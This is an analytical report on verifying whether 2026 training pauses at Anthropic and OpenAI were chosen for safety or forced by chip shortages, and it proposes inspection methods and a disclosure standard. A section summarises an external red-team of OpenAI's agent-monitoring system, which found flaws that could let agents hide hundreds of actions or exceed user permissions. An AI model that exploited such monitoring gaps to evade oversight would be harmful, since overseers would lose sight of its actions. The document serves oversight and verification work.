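*α* is the share's usual daily drift, and *β* measures how strongly the share responds to the market. If *α* were 0, *β* were 1.5 and the market had risen 1% that day, the expected rise would have been 1.5% and the abnormal return 14.4%. The economists would then compare the abnormal return with the share's normal daily swings.

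They would normally estimate *α*, *β* and those swings from months of trading. Anthropic's shares had only six days of trading before 30 November and had already lost about a third of the value they reached on the first day, so a move of 15.9% is less remarkable than it would be for an established company.

Prices within the day would be more informative. Nolan reported that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, after Amodei had published his essay. They then rose by about another 8% by the close. The index funds that had to buy at the close probably affected the later rise more, though other traders may have bought in the morning because they knew the funds would be buying. A fall over the next few days would suggest that the forced buying had pushed the price up temporarily.

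An event study could not separate investors' reaction to the delay from their reaction to the rest of Amodei's essay, in which he also proposed a law that would limit Anthropic's rivals, announced the 14-day rule and described the staff transfers. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI systems should become, so investors may have been reacting to a higher chance of regulation for all AI developers.

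Rivals' share prices don't help much either, though one would expect them to rise if investors thought Anthropic had given up a competitive advantage. OpenAI has no listed shares. Google competes with Anthropic but also invests in it and sells it computing power, so bad news for Anthropic could raise or lower Google's share price.

Better evidence would come from many pauses at several companies, announced on different days without other big news. Even then, economists would learn only what investors expected a pause to do to profits, not why managers chose it. If share prices reliably rose when companies announced pauses, a pause would become weaker evidence of concern for safety, because a company that cared only about its share price would announce one too.

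## Which records and inspections would separate a chosen pause from a forced one?

The best evidence about a delay is the company's internal training schedule, its records of which jobs ran on which chips, and the messages managers wrote while deciding. An inspector who could read them would have to check separately whether the activity stopped and why.

Conduct is easier to check. Customers can see whether a model is on sale, and an inspector could look up a training run in the software that assigns jobs to chips. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a run. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its pretraining delay, and a less honest company could call almost anything small. In six weeks, the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could do about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, enough for 15 runs of 10^25 each. The company and the inspector therefore need to agree beforehand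 on how large a run must be to count, and on a limit for the combined operations of all smaller runs.

An inspector can use six kinds of evidence to apply the counterfactual test, since logs don't show a company's motive. A determined company could fake any one kind, but faking several consistently would be much harder.

### A training plan lodged beforehand

Before a training run is due, the company gives a third party a dated plan with the start date, the rough size of the run, the chips it will use and their delivery dates. If the company chooses to wait, successive versions of the plan should show everything on schedule until somebody decides to move the start date. If late chips caused the delay, the start date should move from version to version as the deliveries slip.

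Such plans would be worth stealing. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Instead of handing over the plan, a company can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Outsiders can't recover a well-prepared document from its hash, but if the company later reveals the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is unchanged.

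A company could defeat the test by filing a start date it never expected to meet. An inspector can partly correct for this by checking how late the company's earlier runs started. If they started four weeks late on average, a six-week delay is only two weeks longer than usual. The company could also publish hashes of several plans with different dates and later reveal whichever suited it, so the rules should allow only one plan for each run.

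Outsiders never saw the original date of Anthropic's postponed run, and Tech Trenches points out that they will not see the date pretraining starts either.

### Chip logs

An inspector would check whether the company had enough chips ready on the run's planned date, and what it used them for instead. A large run needs a block of chips joined by a fast network, so spare chips scattered across several data centres are not enough. If the company chose to wait, the logs should show that someone reserved a working block for the run and then released it to other users, whereas a company short of chips would have had no such block to release.

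OpenAI's August figures on chips moved from Astra to other models are the nearest published example of such a record. Those chips were being used for Astra until the restrictions began, so a chip shortage can't explain why that work stopped.

Readiness is often a matter of degree. Imagine a run that needs 13 weeks on a full cluster, with 70% of the chips ready on time and the rest six weeks late. By starting on time, the company would do 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 weeks' worth of work before the other chips arrived, and would finish after 6 + 8.8 = 14.8 weeks. By waiting for the full cluster, it would finish after 19. The late chips account for only 1.8 weeks of the six-week delay, and the company chose the other 4.2. (Adding chips partway through a run is awkward, so the real split would be less favourable to starting early.)

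A company could make the logs misleading by reserving chips that did not work yet or by recording capability research as safety research. Engineers normally run trial jobs across a whole cluster before a large run, so an inspector could look for those trials to see whether the chips worked. The inspector could also read a random sample of the jobs labeled as safety research.

### Triggers and resumption criteria

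An inspector checks whether the company wrote down, before the pause, what would start and end it. A pause made for safety should begin soon after the trigger and end once the company meets the criterion for ending it. In a forced delay, the company is more likely to write that criterion afterwards, or to relax it when the chips it was waiting for arrive.

OpenAI came closest to meeting the first half in August, when it restricted Astra because the model might reach a danger level in its existing safety framework. In September it promised only to wait until it was confident in its safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

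Anthropic already publishes dated safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with a log of changes. In May 2026, it moved one deadline for experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September and explained that it needed the staff for more general security improvements. A similar log would make it harder for a developer to quietly relax a criterion for ending a pause. But the roadmap doesn't make any training run conditional on meeting a goal.

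The same roadmap sets a target of 1 July 2027 for most of those general improvements, which include hardening the company's systems against theft of model weights. Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January, so unless it has brought that target forward since May, it does not intend to wait for all of them. Outsiders would need to know which improvements must be in place before the run starts.

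The obvious way to pass off a wait for chips as a safety pause is to set a condition for resuming that is certain to be met by the time the chips arrive, such as "satisfactory progress on security". A condition like "no outside team can reach the weights in two weeks of trying" would be harder to meet on a convenient date.

### What happened just before work resumed

If the company was waiting for a safeguard, it should restart soon after finishing it, even if the chips arrived earlier, whereas a company waiting for chips should restart soon after they arrive, whatever the state of the safeguard. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June is a useful check on this test because the cause is known to be a government order. The company began to restore access the day after the government lifted the order.

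The test works only if the two dates are well apart. Anthropic expected its full SpaceX capacity in December. If it also finishes the security work in December, a January start will fit both explanations. If the security work finishes in late January and the run starts a few days later, the safety explanation becomes more likely. A restart close to a delivery could also be a coincidence. If the restart was equally likely to fall on any of 60 days, it would have about a 12% chance of landing within three days of a delivery.

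A company can choose when to declare a safeguard finished, and managers waiting for chips have little reason to hurry. An outside tester should therefore record when the safeguard first worked, and the supplier's invoices should show when the chips arrived.

OpenAI's September halt fits a chosen pause fairly well. OpenAI says it resumed after fixing the flaws its agents had found, and no known shortage ended at the same time. But according to The Straits Times, OpenAI disclosed the 1 October restart only on 23 October, so outsiders could not have checked it at the time.

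### Decision papers and staff testimony

Memos, board minutes and messages from the days around a decision are the most direct evidence of motive. If managers chose to wait for safety reasons, someone probably argued about what the company would lose by delaying a training run that was ready to start. If a shortage of chips caused the delay, the early messages should be about capacity, and safety may not come up until someone drafts the announcement.

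One case from 2026 shows how a company's private document can differ from its public one. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a private version. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A public account of a pause could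 be selective in the same way without saying anything false.

Managers who expect an inspection can decide by telephone to avoid leaving records, or write memos intended to mislead the inspector. Testimony helps because the people who install, schedule and pay for chips are likely to know whether they were late. Anthropic says it gives all full-time employees the unredacted version of its roadmap, so many people there could notice if the public reasons for a delay differed from the internal ones. Employees who testify would need protection from dismissal and from losing their shares, and permission to speak to the inspector despite any confidentiality agreement.

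An inspector should ask staff for dates and instructions instead of general impressions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Asking staff how much safety mattered to the decision would probably produce equally weak evidence. It would be better to ask when they were told that the run had moved and whether their chips were working.

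### Several delays

A company that slows down only when it is short of chips is probably not slowing down for safety alone. If chips were short in half of all weeks and safety concerns arose at random, five pauses would all fall in those weeks about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Two pauses would both do so 25% of the time, which is too often to be suspicious.

An inspector should also count the times a company had a serious safety concern and carried on. Otherwise a company that paused twice and ignored ten warnings would look the same as one that paused both times it was warned.

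A pause would be more convincing evidence that a company chose to stop if it had surplus chips and rivals close behind than if it gave up little by pausing. A company could stage one or two short pauses, but staging them would make less sense the longer they lasted and the more it lost. This comparison isn't possible yet because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have had a surplus. Anthropic says it has always been short of compute, and OpenAI was rationing chips in early 2026.

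### Watching from outside

Governments have treated large-scale pretraining as something they can monitor without reading a company's messages. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that such training takes huge amounts of scarce chips and electricity, so regulators can track them to see who is scaling up. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks. An American executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations a second for a data centre. The example cluster of 100,000 chips can theoretically reach exactly that speed. At 40% efficiency, it would pass the EU's threshold in about three days and the American threshold for a model in 29.

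Those thresholds help a regulator decide which companies to watch, but they are much less useful for telling whether a company has paused one run. For example, a data centre might draw 140 megawatts while training and 120 while the same chips serve customers (both figures are invented). Its electricity meter would show a 14% drop after the switch, but maintenance or cooler weather might also cause that. Serving customers should make power use rise and fall each day, because demand drops at night, but a company could smooth out that pattern by running research in the quiet hours. Leaving all the chips idle would cause an obvious drop, but a company short of compute has no reason to do that.

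Satellite images also cannot show whether the machines in a data centre are training a model or answering questions. They can show buildings, cooling equipment and perhaps waste heat, so they are more useful for checking whether capacity was ready. If a company planned to train in a new data centre in November and the site still had no cooling equipment, that would suggest a forced delay, although a company with many sites could also have planned to use another.

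Researchers also estimate the compute used for a model from its size, its training data and the hardware. These estimates usually come after the model's release and give a total but no start date. OpenAI has published its pretraining scores over time, which could be more useful. In a note of 24 November, METR found that log-perplexity had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, and discussed what further data would help to interpret this. If companies published each score with the run's start and end dates, outsiders could look for gaps between runs. A six-week gap would still be hard to distinguish from the normal spacing between large runs.

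Even perfect observation of pretraining would miss other ways of making AI more capable. Caputo wrote in January 2025 that companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which gain ability by using more compute when they answer. Companies could also use reinforcement learning or use their models internally to make further progress.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI. A pause in pretraining would not remove those three models, so it would probably leave the main source of the acceleration in place.

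The dates of those models also show that a narrow pause may stop very little. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks from late July, yet one of the three models finished training in August or September. The pause may have delayed that model by weeks, or the run may not have needed those environments. Outsiders would need to see the original plan to tell which.

### METR at Anthropic

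METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. The staff saw measures of pretraining, RL and training compute, and forecasts for future models, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report.

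That is close to what an inspector of pauses would want, but METR used it to assess whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. Its estimate of a rough doubling draws on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

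An estimate this rough can't reveal a six-week pause. If Anthropic progressed at twice its old rate for 46 weeks of a year and made no progress for the other six, its average would be 2 × 46/52, or about 1.8 times the old rate. That is well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

METR also left too early to check the pretraining delay. It left on 29 October, three days after Anthropic published its prospectus and before the run was due to start. Its staff could have seen the schedule, or even a decision to change it, but they could not have confirmed that the run didn't start on the planned date.

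Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under agreed terms. Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said they protected commercial secrets and avoided giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

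METR saw no evidence that compute, data or algorithms would be a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. The analysis behind it is redacted from the public report, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The conclusion gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic was waiting for chips, but a company can have enough compute to keep improving its models for a year and still lack a free block of chips in November.

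METR also examined Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This shows that an outsider with private data can publicly challenge a company's reading of its own rules, as someone checking a resumption criterion would have to do.

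### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The review at OpenAI was smaller. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one person from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the company's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The two reviewers could read OpenAI's internal code and the instructions given to its monitoring models, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know what share of agents' work the company monitored, and whether an agent could switch off or get around the monitoring.

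The external evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents act with all of a user's permissions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but that they had not verified the fixes. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't cover the changes OpenAI was making during its pause.

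OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the two evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They worked on OpenAI's devices, and staff accompanied them on site. Such rules exist partly because the companies fear that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival.

The exercise began the day after OpenAI shut down its compromised service and overlapped with the company's restrictions on Astra. Two outsiders with deep access were therefore on OpenAI's premises during the summer's stoppages, but neither the scope of their work nor the published summary includes a check on whether training had stopped. None of the reviews in METR's published list is described as a check on a pause either.

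Both exercises came before the kind of evaluation the two companies promised in September. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators in Anthropic's pacing commitment. Amodei wants a law to require such evaluators. Evaluators with access can settle why a company paused only if their terms of reference include that question, they are present on the planned start date, and they are free to publish the answer.

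### The 2026 cases

In the table, "passed" means public evidence favours a chosen pause made for safety, "failed" means it favours another cause, and "no evidence" means it favours neither. The first test is easy for work that was already running, because nobody needs a plan to show that the work could have continued. Nearly every pass still relies on the company's own account.

| Case | Earlier plan | Chips ready | Criteria set in advance | Timing of restart | Papers and testimony | Several delays |
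|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: hold on Mythos Preview | No evidence | Failed for subscriptions; otherwise no evidence | Failed: the known condition was efficiency | No evidence: safeguards and a cheaper model arrived together | Mixed: leaked drafts gave both reasons | No evidence |
| OpenAI: two-week RL pause | Passed: work was running | No evidence: a needed service was down for part of the time | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
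| OpenAI: restrictions on Astra | Passed: work was running | Passed: chips moved to other models | Passed for the trigger | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| OpenAI: September halt | Passed: work was running | No evidence | No evidence | Passed: restart followed repairs | No evidence | No evidence |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Passed: work was running | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
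| Anthropic: pretraining delay | No evidence of the original date | No evidence | No evidence | Not yet known | No evidence | No evidence |

### A minimum disclosure

A company could fill many of these gaps without publishing its logs or memos. For each run above an agreed size, it would publish:

- a hash of the dated plan, before the run is due;
- the planned and new start dates, once it decides on a delay;
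- whether at least 90% of the chips were working on the planned date;
- the rough shares of compute that went to customers, RL, safety work and other research before and during the delay;
- the condition for starting, and later the date on which the company met it.

In a page or two, an embedded evaluator could confirm each item against the company's records and say whether the company had removed anything the conclusion depended on. Rivals would learn roughly when a run was due and how the company divides its compute. Amodei has already disclosed the rough timing of his company's run. The compute split is more sensitive, but rounding the shares to the nearest 10% would hide most of what a competitor could use. A company short of chips might not want to admit the shortage, although Anthropic already has in its prospectus.

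Anthropic can no longer lodge the original plan for its postponed run. But companies usually keep old versions of their schedules, so an evaluator could still check what the November plan looked like in September, before anyone had a reason to change it. Anthropic also aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. These are mainly meant to catch theft and sabotage, but an evaluator could also use them to see when the run started and which chips it used.
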